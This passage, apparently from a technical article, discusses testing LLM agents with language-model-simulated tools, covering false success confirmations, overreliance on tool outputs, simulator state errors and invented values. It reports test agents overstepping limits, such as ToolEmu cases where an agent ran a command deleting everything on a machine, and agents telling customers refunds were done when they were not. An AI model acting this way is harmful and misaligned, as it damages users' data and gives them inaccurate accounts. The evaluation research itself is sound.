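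By this standard, agents failed in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83%. The rate ranged from 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 96% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw. Sheng and colleagues describe the cases as controlled stress tests and don't claim that deployed agents fail this often. They also used feedback from earlier runs to generate later cases, which may have made those cases harder. The standard would probably count all 101 adoptions in the blocked flight change as the agent's error, since every admitted case had a way to check.

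Failing to read evidence and misusing it may also need different remedies. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave agents one tool that returned short search snippets and another that opened the full passages. Among 3,807 wrong answers, 47% to 50% showed only signs of insufficient reading, while 20% to 21% came from agents that had read relevant evidence and showed no such signs. One of the three question sets lacked the labels needed to identify the second group fully, so the true gap is probably smaller. When the harness required agents to open a passage before answering, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 percentage points on questions where they had previously opened none.

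An agent may also have learned the correct answer in training. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, argue that adopting a false result doesn't by itself show overreliance, because tools are meant to provide what the model lacks. They therefore also measured adoption on questions that each model usually answered correctly without a tool. Across 14 models, agents adopted plausible false search results in 68.0% of all cases and 56.4% of cases involving those questions. For a code tool that returned wrong arithmetic, the rates were 35.5% and 33.5%.

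The arithmetic result is the stronger evidence of overreliance, because the correct answer to a multiplication doesn't change. A search result may reasonably override what a model learned in training, since the facts may have changed. SSCBench counts knowledge from training as counterevidence only if the information also appears in the run.

Whether the agent is at fault also depends on what the tool's success response is supposed to mean. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors (2026)* describes laboratory equipment whose control software returns success as soon as it accepts a command, so the agent has to read the device's state afterwards to learn whether the command took effect. In one case the software accepted a command and discarded it, and the caller believed that a power supply was on when it was off. An agent that knows success means only that the command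 was accepted is at fault if it doesn't check, even if it sees no evidence that the command failed. In SSCBench, success from the airline tool is supposed to mean that the update is complete, so trusting it is more reasonable.

Checking tool results takes extra model calls. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a calendar might rename the field `attendees` to `guests`, accept a call with the old name and store an event without participants. Instructing agents to read back each result raised success from 46% to 91% when the documentation was complete. Agents with this instruction made 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents whose experience was still up to date.

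Whether checking a tool's result is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong, how much an error costs, and how much the check costs. Suppose a payment system falsely confirms one $80 refund in 1,000, and a status check costs two cents. Checking every refund then costs $20 for each unpaid one it catches. At ten cents per check, it costs $100, which is more than the refund. A test that injects the fault into every run can't measure the real failure rate used in this calculation.

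### Which claim each count supports

The 141 runs with a blocked flight change support several claims, each with its own denominator:

| Count | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| 101 of 141 runs (72%) | How often the false confirmation spread into the agent's messages or actions |
| 84 of 141 runs (60%) | How often agents used the confirmation before they had evidence against it |
| 17 of 57 runs with timely evidence (30%) | How often agents relied on the confirmation despite that evidence |
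| 17 of 101 adoptions (17%) | What share of the adoptions happened despite timely evidence |
| 44 of 101 adoptions (44%) | What share of the adoptions came from runs where evidence appeared at any time |

The last count doesn't show that agents ignored evidence, because in 27 of the 44 runs the evidence arrived after the first use. The 30% should also be broken down by model, since it combines a rate of about half for DeepSeek Flash with 1 of 29 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

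If these counts show that agents mostly act before they have evidence, a developer can have the harness do the checking. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures (2026)* proposes a read-only check after each write, which returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" covers systems that take time to show a change, where an early "false" might lead the agent to issue a second refund.

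Such a check doesn't help much if the agent disregards the result. When Xu and colleagues made their services return the stored record after every write, success rose from 45% to 79%, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the wrong state and didn't try to fix the error.

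## How does a language model stand in for a tool?

Most of the experiments so far ran on real tools or on programs written to imitate them. A language model can also stand in for the tool. It receives the agent's call and a description of `issue_refund`, and writes a response that a payment system might return. Evaluators can then test an agent on a tool they never built, but they need a way to check that the responses are right.

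### Why evaluators simulate tools

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gecko* that real online services may charge fees or limit the number of calls, and that a mistaken call can publish a private post or send an email that nobody can take back. The training method in *PhGPO* (2026) uses simulated tools partly to avoid such side effects.

Services also disappear. ToolBench, a benchmark from 2023, relies on a large collection of public online tools. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) called those tools again for *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the tool was unavailable, and some because the service refused access. Other tools still work but return data that changes daily, such as weather reports and share prices. Applications like Slack and Instagram need a personal account, and an evaluator can't publish its contents with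 a benchmark.

The main advantage of a simulated tool for testing rare results is that the evaluator controls the tool's state. An evaluator who wants to know what a booking agent does when a flight is full can't arrange that with a real airline. In *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the simulator receives data about the current state along with the call, so the evaluator can write that no seats remain and the booking tool returns "no seat available". An evaluator can set up a refund that the customer's bank rejected three days later in the same way.

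### One simulated call

Zhang and colleagues built Gecko so that an agent can rehearse a task on simulated tools before attempting it on real ones. An evaluator can use the same steps in a test. For the refund, a simulator of this kind starts with four inputs:

| Input | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Specification | `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and returns a status and a refund number |
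| Arguments | Order L-2207, $80 |
| History | The agent has looked up the order and received a price of $80 |
| Scenario state | The lamp arrived broken, and the shop has not refunded it |

It then processes the call:

1. Ordinary code checks the call against the specification. It rejects a tool name that doesn't exist, a missing argument, or an amount written as text instead of a number.
2. A language model checks whether the arguments make sense. For example, a share-price tool may expect a ticker such as AAPL. "Apple Inc." has the right data type but is not a ticker.
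3. A language model writes a response in the promised format, such as `{"status": "refunded", "refund_id": "RF-58213"}`.
4. A language model updates the state. Gecko stores the state as a short text, so "not refunded" becomes "refunded $80".

If either check fails, the agent receives an error message and the simulator skips the last two steps.

The model has to invent the refund number, which is harmless unless the agent's next step depends on it.

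The code in step 1 is more reliable than the model in step 2. On a set of simple calls, Gecko accepted every correct call and caught every format error, but it caught only 63% to 71% of errors in meaning, depending on the model. When it misses one, the agent receives a success message where the real tool would have returned an error, so the test doesn't cover the error case.

Zhang and colleagues could not measure steps 3 and 4 directly, because they had no correct responses to compare with. Instead, they had a language model judge whether an agent had completed its task, once with responses from the benchmark's own tools and once with Gecko's. The judge recognised 96.7% of successful solutions with the benchmark's responses and 91.3% with Gecko's, so Gecko's responses occasionally made a correct solution look like a failure. It recognised 87.5% of failed solutions with either set of responses.

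### When the response is right and the state is wrong

Later responses depend on the state update. Suppose the simulator returns "refunded" in step 3 but doesn't record the refund in step 4. A status check then finds no refund, and the agent may reasonably issue another. The evaluator sees a duplicate refund and may blame the agent, although the cause was an unplanned false acknowledgement from the simulator.

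*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such mistakes. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full state before a call, the call itself and the tool's source code. This is more information than most simulators get. Each model had to predict the tool's response and every change to the state. The researchers then ran the real code and counted only exact matches as correct.

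When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly in 99% to 100% of cases, which only required them to leave it alone. All seven did much worse when the state had to change. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the results were:

| Changes to the state | Response correct | State correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

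With one or two changes, most responses were correct but most states were wrong. An agent would have noticed nothing until a later call.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. Some tools store values such as the time of the call, which a model may be unable to work out from its inputs, and a single wrong timestamp counts as a failure. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Responses had to match exactly too, and when a call should have failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the correct response in only 15% of cases because it returned the error message without the surrounding structure.

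A simple remedy is to let a program keep the state and use the language model only to write text.

### What determines the response

Simulators differ in how much they leave to the model:

| Design | What determines the response | What happens after an unexpected call |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Text that the evaluator wrote in advance | The agent gets the same text, even if it no longer fits |
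| Code with a database | A program's rules and its stored records | The program handles the call if its rules cover it |
| Replay | The saved response to an identical call | The simulator has no response to return |
| Retrieval plus generation | Saved responses to similar calls, which a model may adapt | The model adapts a saved response or rejects the call |
| Free generation | A model working from the tool's description and the context | The agent gets a plausible response to almost anything |

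A fixed response works well for the one result the evaluator wants to force, but less well for the calls around it. For example, a status tool that always returns "no refund" will do so even after a successful refund.

Code with a database keeps later responses consistent with earlier actions. The business systems in CARE work this way, and only executed actions change their state. But someone has to write the code for each tool.

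Free generation needs the least preparation. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) includes an optional simulator in which a language model reads an MCP server's documentation and produces the tool's outputs. The simulator in PhGPO receives the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments and a shortened history of recent calls. In a long run, that history can omit a refund made twenty calls earlier, so the model has no record of it.

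StableToolBench first looks for a saved response to the same call, then tries the real tool, and uses GPT-4 Turbo to simulate a response only if both fail. The model receives the tool's documentation and up to five saved calls as examples. The server saves every new response, so a repeated call gets the same answer.

How often replay works depends on the agent. Guo and colleagues found saved responses for about 97% of the calls from agents whose earlier runs had helped fill the store. For agents based on newer models, the share ranged from 76% to 91%. Replay will often fail just after a fault, as with AgentCheck's recordings.

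### Firefly's mix of replay and generation

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, used retrieval plus generation to train and test agents on 993 real tools. A strong model first explored the tools and saved every call and response. During a test, the simulator compares each new call with the saved ones. Over 124,765 calls by a small model at various stages of training, the outcomes were:

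| How the call compares with saved calls | What the agent receives | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The saved response | 33.1% |
| Same meaning, according to a language model | The saved response | 18.4% |
| Different in a minor detail | A new response based on saved ones | 13.8% |
| Different in meaning | An error | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues report that 78.9% of delivered responses, excluding errors, are byte-identical copies of real outputs. Of all calls, 51.5% got a real output. A real output can be the wrong one, because in 18.4% of calls a language model accepted a saved response to a differently worded call.

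Lu and colleagues deliberately return an error when a call is far from any recording. They built each task from a recorded solution, so such calls are probably unnecessary, and returning an error avoids inventing data. Most errors seem to follow mistakes by the agent. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed in a major way from the saved ones, compared with 13.8% in successful runs.

In a test of rare tool results, however, this design adds unplanned faults. More than a third of calls returned an error, including some that the real tool would have answered.

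Firefly also avoids the hardest tools. Lu and colleagues started with about 3,000 tool servers and kept 240, partly because they excluded any server that stores information from earlier calls or requires a login. A refund tool would be excluded for both reasons. Replay works for looking up when someone registered a web address, but it can't by itself show whether a second refund would go through.

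### A forced timeout on a simulated tool

Evaluators can inject a fault into one call and have a model simulate the rest. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, has an experimental feature for this. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, the simulator intercepts each call and goes through these options in order:

1. If the call matches an injected error or fixed response, the agent gets that.
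2. Otherwise, if the tool has a mock strategy, a language model writes the response.
3. If the tool isn't in the configuration, the real tool runs.

A configuration for the refund could look like this:

```python
EnvironmentSimulationConfig(
    tool_simulation_configs=[
        ToolSimulationConfig(
            tool_name="issue_refund",
            injection_configs=[
                InjectionConfig(
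                    match_args={"order_id": "L-2207"},
                    injected_error=InjectedError(
                        injected_http_error_code=504,
                        error_message="Gateway timeout.",
                    ),
                ),
            ],
            mock_strategy_type=MockStrategy.MOCK_STRATEGY_TOOL_SPEC,
        ),
        ToolSimulationConfig(
            tool_name="get_refund_status",
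            mock_strategy_type=MockStrategy.MOCK_STRATEGY_TOOL_SPEC,
        ),
    ],
    environment_data='{"orders": [{"id": "L-2207", "price_usd": 80}]}',
)
```

If the agent refunds order L-2207, it receives the 504 error and no model is involved. If it refunds a different order, a model writes the response. The model also answers every call to `get_refund_status`, using the tool's specification, the order data and a list of the items that earlier calls created. If the agent asks for an item that no call created, the model should return a "not found" error.

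With the third option, the test sends real emails if the agent also has a `send_email` tool that the evaluator forgets to list.

This configuration doesn't specify whether the refund went through before the timeout. The injected error returns before the model runs, so the simulator probably never records a refund, and a status check will most likely find none. In that case, the evaluator has tested only the harmless kind of timeout, where no refund was made.

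To test the costly one, the evaluator could add a fixed response to `get_refund_status` that reports the refund as complete. But an agent that checks the status before issuing the refund would also get that response and correctly conclude that it had nothing to do. The documented settings can match a call's arguments or apply a fault with a given probability, but they can't limit a fault to the first call, so a fault with the default probability of 100% also recurs on every retry. A simulated payment service written in code, with its own record of refunds, handles both cases more easily.

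ADK lets users set a random seed for faults that occur with some probability. The seed doesn't control what the language model writes, so two runs with the same seed can have the same faults but different responses from the simulated tools.

### ToolEmu and its adversarial emulator

Testing agents on tools simulated by a language model goes back to ToolEmu, a 2023 system. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) wanted to find dangerous mistakes without building a test environment for every tool. They gave GPT-4 a tool's specification and the agent's input, and GPT-4 wrote the tool's output. They call this kind of simulator an emulator.

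The benchmark has 144 test cases and 36 sets of tools, including tools for banking, email, smart locks and traffic control. For seven of these sets, no similar tool was publicly available yet. In each test case, a well-meaning user gives an instruction that leaves out something important. For example, one user asks the agent to delete some files to free disk space, but doesn't say which files or that system files must stay.

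With the standard emulator, the simulated disk might contain only old downloads, so a careless agent would do no harm. Ruan and colleagues therefore added an adversarial emulator. It also receives the evaluator's description of the risk in each case, such as data loss from indiscriminate deletion, and sets up a state in which that risk is likely to arise. For instance, it might put a folder of family photos among the temporary files.

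GPT-4 also flagged the runs in which the agent had done something risky. Human annotators then checked each flagged failure, which counted as valid if the emulated responses could have come from real tools and the risk was genuine.

| | Standard emulator | Adversarial emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations that were realistic | 91.9% | 85.6% |
| Failures flagged per 100 cases | about 55 | about 73 |
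| Valid failures per 100 cases | 39.6 | 50.0 |
| Share of flagged failures that were valid | 72.5% | 68.8% |

The often-quoted 68.8% is for the adversarial emulator. It found about ten more valid failures per 100 cases than the standard emulator, and about eight more false alarms. The extra valid failures are worth the extra false alarms if people check the results afterwards, as Ruan and colleagues intended.

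The 68.8% covers only failures that the system flagged, not those it missed. The emulator deliberately made risky states common, so the figure doesn't measure how often a deployed agent would fail. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other about safety, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ruan and colleagues also tried to reproduce seven failures of a ChatGPT agent on a real computer, and six occurred there too. Setting up the real versions took eight hours, compared with 15 minutes for the emulated ones. In one failure, the agent ran a command that deletes everything on the machine.

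No single system seems to have replaced ToolEmu. Gecko and SynthTools keep the language model but add checks in code and an explicit state. StableToolBench and Firefly use recorded responses where they can. ADK lets the evaluator write the rare result into the configuration, so every agent can get the same result. The adversarial emulator can still find a dangerous state the evaluator hadn't thought of, but it may give two agents different states in the same test case.

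### Checking simulated responses against real ones

In 2024, Guo and colleagues tested whether people could tell simulated tool responses from real ones. They took 70 working tools and paired each real response with a simulated one. Three annotators read the tool's description and decided which response looked more like the output of an actual tool. The annotators often called a tie, and otherwise chose the simulated response more often than the real one. In a separate check of 50 simulated responses, 90% reasonably followed the tool's documentation.

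This test measures whether a response looks plausible, which was enough for Guo and colleagues' purposes. They argue that a simulated weather tool needs to return a reasonable temperature, not the true one. A simulated refund tool has to meet a higher standard, because "refunded" and "pending" are equally plausible but require different next steps from the agent.

Castellani and colleagues compared their simulator in SynthTools with 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are ordinary programs. They gave the simulator the same starting data as the tools and made 161 calls. The simulator's response matched the program's in 151, or 94%. In most of the other ten, the simulator and the program ran their checks in a different order. If a call has both a wrong password and a missing amount, for example, one may report the password and the other the amount. This is a small error in most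 tests, but it matters when the test is about how the agent responds to a particular error message.

They also checked 698 responses from tools that SynthTools had generated. For 498 of them, the scenario data contained the correct response, and the simulator returned it 98% of the time. People reviewed the other 200, which included responses to invalid calls and to requests for data that the scenario didn't contain, and judged 94% correct. Where the scenario didn't contain the data, "correct" can only mean that the response was reasonable.

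Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, got a much worse result from a model that had only the documentation. They were simulating applications that need a personal account, and they argue that documentation often omits a tool's unwritten rules and the way it handles errors. So they learned the rules from the real tools:

1. They set up test accounts, and annotators wrote valid calls for every tool.
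2. A language model altered these calls to make them invalid, for example by leaving out a required field, exceeding a limit or combining options that contradict each other.
3. They ran all the calls on the real tools and saved the responses.
4. A language model read the saved calls and wrote a Python program that imitates each tool and stores its data.

The model writes a program once, before the test. During the test, that program answers the tool calls, so identical calls in the same state should get the same result.

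Wang and colleagues compared this method with simulation from documentation alone, using Lark, an office application with calendars and chat. They used 50 recorded calls, half of which had succeeded on the real service, and restored the state that existed before each call.

| | Program based on real calls | Model with documentation only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a call that really succeeded | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
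| Rejected a call that really failed | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Agreed with the real tool overall | 94% | 58% |

Half the calls were successful, so random guessing would score 50%, and 58% is hardly better. The model with documentation rejected more than half of the valid calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to rules it made up. It also tended to return generic error messages instead of Lark's specific codes. An agent tested with this model would face errors the real service never produces and miss some that it does produce.

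SynthTools' simulator also works from a specification, yet it matched real code in 94% of calls, probably because the specification was better. SynthTools' own tools come with a list of their constraints and error messages, and ACEBench's tools are relatively simple, whereas Lark is a commercial product with rules that its documentation doesn't mention. Both comparisons are small, and the one on Lark covers a single application, so neither percentage reliably indicates how well a simulated payment system would work.

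Before relying on a simulator, an evaluator can record some calls to the real tool, including ones that fail, and check that the simulator gives matching responses. This check covers only errors that a caller can provoke. Sending a bad order number to `issue_refund` shows how the payment system rejects it, but no choice of arguments makes the system pay $80 and then lose the connection, so the evaluator still has to write that result into the test.

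## What happens when the simulator invents a value the scenario leaves open?

Suppose an evaluator writes a scenario in which `issue_refund` times out on the first call, and has a language model simulate the rest of the shop's systems. The scenario doesn't specify whether the $80 refund left the account before the timeout. When a simulated response depends on that fact, such as a status check or a list of the customer's payments, the simulator makes it up. An *invented value* is a value in a simulated response that neither the scenario nor the recorded state determines.

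### A failure rate that measures the simulator

In a hypothetical test, an agent gets the timeout in 40 runs and immediately retries every time. The evaluator passes a run if the customer ends up with exactly one refund. In 30 runs, the simulator produces a payment list in which the first refund went through, so the retry creates a duplicate and the run fails. In the other 10, the first refund never happened, so the retry issues the only refund and the run passes. The measured failure rate is 75%.

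The agent did the same thing in all 40 runs, so the 75% failure rate is just the share of runs in which the simulator chose "committed". A different simulator might choose it in only 4 runs of 40, and the same agent would then have a failure rate of 10%. More runs don't fix this. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 86% with 40 runs and would shrink to a percentage point or so either side of 75% with 4,000, but it would still measure how often this simulator chooses "committed".

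Let *p* be the probability that the simulator invents "committed", *F_c* the agent's failure rate when the refund was committed, and *F_s* its failure rate when it was not. The measured failure rate is then

*p* × *F_c* + (1 − *p*) × *F_s*.

For the agent that always retries, *F_c* is 1 and *F_s* is 0, so the result is *p*. Another agent might never retry and always tell the customer the refund is done. It fails only when the refund never happened, so its failure rate is 1 − *p*.

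| How often the simulator invents "committed" | Agent that always retries | Agent that never retries |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of runs | 75% failures | 25% failures |
| 10% of runs | 10% failures | 90% failures |

The simulator's choice determines which agent looks safer, even if the evaluator uses the same simulator for both.

The evaluator could judge the agent's decision instead of the outcome. If the verdict rule requires a status check before any retry, the first agent fails in all 40 runs, whatever the simulator invents later. But when an agent does check, the simulator has to invent a status, and that status determines what the agent should do next.

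### Harmless details and decisive values

Most invented values do no harm. An evaluator can find the ones that matter by replacing each value with another that the scenario allows and checking whether the agent's correct next step changes.

| What the scenario leaves open | Does the correct next step depend on it? |
|---|---|
| The time the payment system took to respond to the order lookup | No |
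| The refund number | No, but later responses have to repeat the same number |
| Whether the first refund went through | Yes, because it makes a retry right or wrong |
| Whether the payment system recognises repeated requests | Yes, because a retry is then safe |
| The date the lamp arrived | Yes, if the shop accepts refund requests only within 30 days |

StableToolBench requires only that a simulated value be reasonable. That standard is good enough for the first row but not for the last three, where two reasonable values require different actions from the agent. The arrival date is easy to overlook because only the shop's policy shows why it matters.

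### How well models keep track of state

A simulator also has to stay consistent with earlier facts, whether the evaluator wrote them or the simulator invented them. EnvSimBench tests this, but makes it easier by letting the models read the tool's source code. Liu and colleagues took its 400 calls from 167 synthetic environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. Of these calls, 100 left the state unchanged and 300 changed between 1 and 12 items.

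For all 300 state-changing calls, the seven models did as follows:

| Model | Response correct | State correct | State correct with reasoning turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3% | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 81.7% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
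| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% | 10.0% | 19.0% |

Most of the models are too close to rank. Reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2 but made little difference to the others. The low response scores for MiniMax and Claude come largely from formatting.

Two thirds of these calls changed three to six items, which pulls the averages down. Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes. On that set, the models got the state right in 53% to 81% of calls with one change, 22% to 39% with two, and 1% to 6% with five. A refund could easily make five changes by updating the order's status, the shop's balance, the customer's history and the time of the last update, and by creating a refund record.

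Models did better when one call repeated the same change, such as blocking ten consecutive days in a rental calendar, so difficulty depends on more than the number of changes.

Timestamps and other values that depend on the time of the call are invented in the strict sense, but only 23% to 28% of the wrong states with three or more changes involved one. Models more often left something out. When a call should have created new items, they omitted them in 68% to 79% of these failures.

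For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong states with three or more changes came with an exactly correct response, which hides the error from the agent.

The environments are synthetic, and some groups are small. The real code rejected only 20 of the 400 calls. Liu and colleagues caution that environments with unwritten rules need separate testing. A simulator would probably do worse without source code to read.

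### Contradictions and errors that nobody planned

Some of the mistakes in EnvSimBench would be serious in a test of an agent. In one case, a call marks task T-002 as completed, and the real code accepts it because the state in the prompt lists the task as in progress. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned an error stating that the task was already completed. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the same call because of an unmet dependency, though there was none, and MiniMax-M2.7 rejected it because it couldn't find the task, though the state listed it.

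In a refund test, the simulator would make the equivalent mistake if `issue_refund` returned "already refunded" when the scenario states that the shop hasn't refunded the order. The agent would reasonably tell the customer that the money is on its way. If the verdict rule then compares the final state with the goal, the agent fails because it believed its tool. This is a silent fault, but it isn't in any fault plan, so the evaluator has no reason to look for counterevidence.

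In another EnvSimBench case, the call adds three valid wildlife observations. Four models rejected the whole batch. DeepSeek-V3.2 called the observations duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 treated latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 reported success but stored wrong details.

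Taking the majority answer from several models can fail to catch such errors. In the wildlife case, the majority was wrong, and three of the models gave the same false reason. For a call that returned borrowed equipment, four models gave the item the same plausible status, which doesn't appear anywhere in the tool's code. Liu and colleagues suggest that models fall back on general knowledge of how such systems usually work. If so, different models will share some mistakes, and agreement between them is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

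In the refund test, a simulator might invent a rule that refunds above $50 need a manager's approval. Real shops have such rules, so the response looks realistic. A good agent then passes the case to a manager and never encounters the planned timeout. The evaluator can detect this by counting the runs that reach the timeout, but needs the transcript to see that the simulator's invented rule prevented it.

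### When the tested branch disappears

Even without returning an error, a simulator can keep the agent from reaching the tested branch. If the scenario gives no arrival date for the lamp, the simulator may write that it arrived 45 days ago. Under a 30-day refund limit, the agent then correctly refuses and never calls `issue_refund`.

A simulator may also return no useful information when an agent leaves the route that the designers expected. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a simulator, built for SLATE, a benchmark with 1,000 e-commerce tools. The researchers had Claude 3.7 write the customer requests, a reference plan for each, and the result of every tool call in the plan.

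During a test, the simulator looks up the agent's call in a table of these results. If the call matches one in the plan, ignoring small differences such as date format, the agent gets the stored result. Any other call gets the tool's default response, which is deliberately uninformative. This makes runs repeatable and keeps the simulator from inventing anything new during them. Firefly rejects unmatched calls for the same reason.

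But suppose an evaluator added the refund timeout to a simulator of this kind, and the plan contained only the order lookup and the refund. A careful agent would call `get_refund_status` after the timeout, but that call isn't in the plan, so the agent would learn nothing from it. A careless agent would send `issue_refund` again with the same arguments. That call would match the table and return the stored confirmation. The table doesn't count refunds, so it wouldn't show the duplicate.

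SLATE was designed to measure whether agents choose the right tools from a large collection. Wei and colleagues note that its simulator doesn't reproduce slow responses, retry rules or temporary failures. SLATE grades the final result, so an unnecessary call along the way doesn't by itself fail a run.

In SLATE, a standard agent completed 29.3% of the tasks, and 86.3% when it had records from other tasks in the same benchmark. Some of that gain may come from learning which tools the reference plans tend to use rather than from getting better at the tasks.

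### Responses that give away the answer

A simulator that has access to the correct answer can leak it. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a simulator to train small models to recover from mistakes. When a small model's tool call has the right format but doesn't match the reference call, the simulator writes an error message, and the small model then practises correcting its call. The simulator, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples, receives both the failed call and the reference call.

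The researchers instruct the simulator to help the agent understand the error without revealing the answer. Two people rated 100 of its messages and judged 96% free of leaks, but their standard may have been lenient. The paper's example of a message that reveals nothing is "parameter status expects value OPEN", which supplies the missing value. A real tool might return the same message if its documentation listed `OPEN` as the only valid option, but the simulator can write it because `OPEN` is in the reference call.

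Using such a simulator for evaluation can also make an agent look better at correcting itself than it is. If the agent refunds $60 instead of $80, a real payment system sends $60 and returns a confirmation. Fission-GRPO's simulator would return an error because the call differs from the reference. That error would alert the agent to a mistake that would go unnoticed in the shop.

The approach works for training. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, Qwen3-8B scored 42.75% after standard reinforcement learning, 44.00% when the recovery practice used the same generic message for every error, and 46.75% when it used the specific messages. The leaderboard's tools are ordinary programs, so the simulator couldn't leak answers during these tests.

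If a simulator used for training invents an error, the agent may learn something wrong, but a later test on independent tools can reveal that. In an evaluation, the simulated responses are part of the measurement, so no later step corrects the mistake.

### Simulators that favour success or trouble

A simulator can also be biased towards one outcome when several are possible. SLATE's prompt for generating the stored result of the last tool in a plan called for a result that "clearly resolves the user's request", such as a confirmation. That suits a reference plan, which is supposed to end successfully.

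Using the same instruction to answer live calls after a fault would lead the evaluator to overestimate the agent. If the agent's last call is `get_refund_status`, the simulator will tend to return "refunded", so an agent that didn't reissue a refund that never went through would pass. Repeated runs would give the same wrong result.

By contrast, *MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) generates high-risk tasks on purpose, because examples of dangerous behaviour are expensive and hazardous to collect on real machines. It simulates a computer in text to produce training data for a safety module, which corrects an agent's risky reasoning before the agent acts. As with ToolEmu's adversarial emulator, the rate of bad outcomes in such a simulation isn't an estimate of the rate anywhere else.

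### Values that must match and values that need only be plausible

An evaluator checking a simulator needs to be strict about decisive values and lenient about filler. EnvSimBench compares values exactly, which is too strict for filler.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) grades simulators in two ways. The Qwen Team trained two models to simulate environments in seven areas, including terminals, web pages, phones and tools on MCP servers. These models are mainly used to train other agents. To grade such simulators, the team recorded what real environments returned to five frontier models on nine existing benchmarks. A judge compares each simulated response with the real output and rates it on five dimensions. Separately, rule-based programs run exact checks of particular simulation abilities.

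One of the paper's sample interactions shows why a grader needs both a program and a judge. An agent copies an online code repository into the folder `/tmp/express`, and the terminal prints the folder's name and a download speed of 8.53 MiB/s. The name follows from the agent's command, so a simulator must reproduce it exactly, which a simple program can check. The speed depends on the network, so a judge can accept a different value such as 7.9 MiB/s, though 7.9 million MiB/s would be absurd.

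For the refund, an evaluator could write down the two groups before the test:

| Must match the scenario or state | Need only be plausible |
|---|---|
| Order number and amount | Response time |
| Whether the refund went through | Name of the payment processor |
| Number of refunds so far | Wording of a greeting or footer |
| Refund number, after its first use | Refund number, at its first use |

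With a recording of the real output, a judge can tell that a simulated "pending" is wrong when the real system returned "refunded". A rare timeout usually has no such recording, so the judge can only check the simulated response against the scenario. If the scenario leaves the refund's status open, the judge has no basis for rejecting either value. Better grading can therefore catch contradictions, but it can't determine which status is correct when the scenario doesn't specify one.

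### Completing the scenario

The simplest remedy is to specify the decisive values in advance, as the line `real_effect: committed` does in the refund plan. The evaluator can run 20 tests with the refund committed and 20 with it not committed, and report the two failure rates separately.

A good specification also covers what follows from the fault, because an agent that investigates with other commands should get answers that fit it. In one example in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the simulator must make a software package installation fail because the disk is full. The instruction specifies the exact error, and that the download finishes first, a downloaded file remains, and the temporary folder then shows as full.

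A longer specification can contradict itself, as the same example shows. Its description of the starting state lists 41 GB of free disk space, but the instruction a few lines later describes a machine with only 2 GB free. If an agent checks the disk before installing anything, the simulator has to choose between the two figures. An evaluator can catch some of these conflicts by storing each fact once and generating the prompt from the stored facts.

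Nobody can foresee every question an agent will ask. Writing out the facts by hand may take an hour for a single important branch, but doing it for hundreds of generated scenarios removes much of the time saving that made a simulated tool attractive.

### Keeping invented values consistent

A shared state store saves each fact when it first appears, so that later responses can't contradict it. According to Zhang and colleagues, simulators that rely only on a language model can lose track of files that the agent created or invent system states. MirrorGuard's simulator therefore keeps the open windows and the file system in structured records. A file exists until an action deletes it, and only one window can be active at a time.

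In tests with real graphical interfaces, a safety module trained on the resulting data reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour in ByteDance's UI-TARS agent from 66.5% to 13.0%. This is evidence that the data was useful for training, but the tests didn't show how much the state store contributed or how many simulated responses were right.

In the refund example, a store would make every later status check agree with the first one. This prevents contradictions, but it doesn't change the 75%. If the simulator first invents "committed" in 30 of 40 runs, the store keeps that value in all 30. To remove the bias, the evaluator has to choose the value, or at least draw it at random with known probabilities before the run starts.

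Someone also has to design the records and write the rules for updating them. If a language model makes the updates, the EnvSimBench results suggest that it will often omit some. Training a simulator for the task helps only a little. Liu and colleagues' trained model, with 4 billion parameters, got about 27% of the state-changing calls right, compared with 23% for the best of the seven larger models without reasoning. It's much cheaper to run, but it got only 2% right when a call required five changes.

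### Stopping the run when a value is missing

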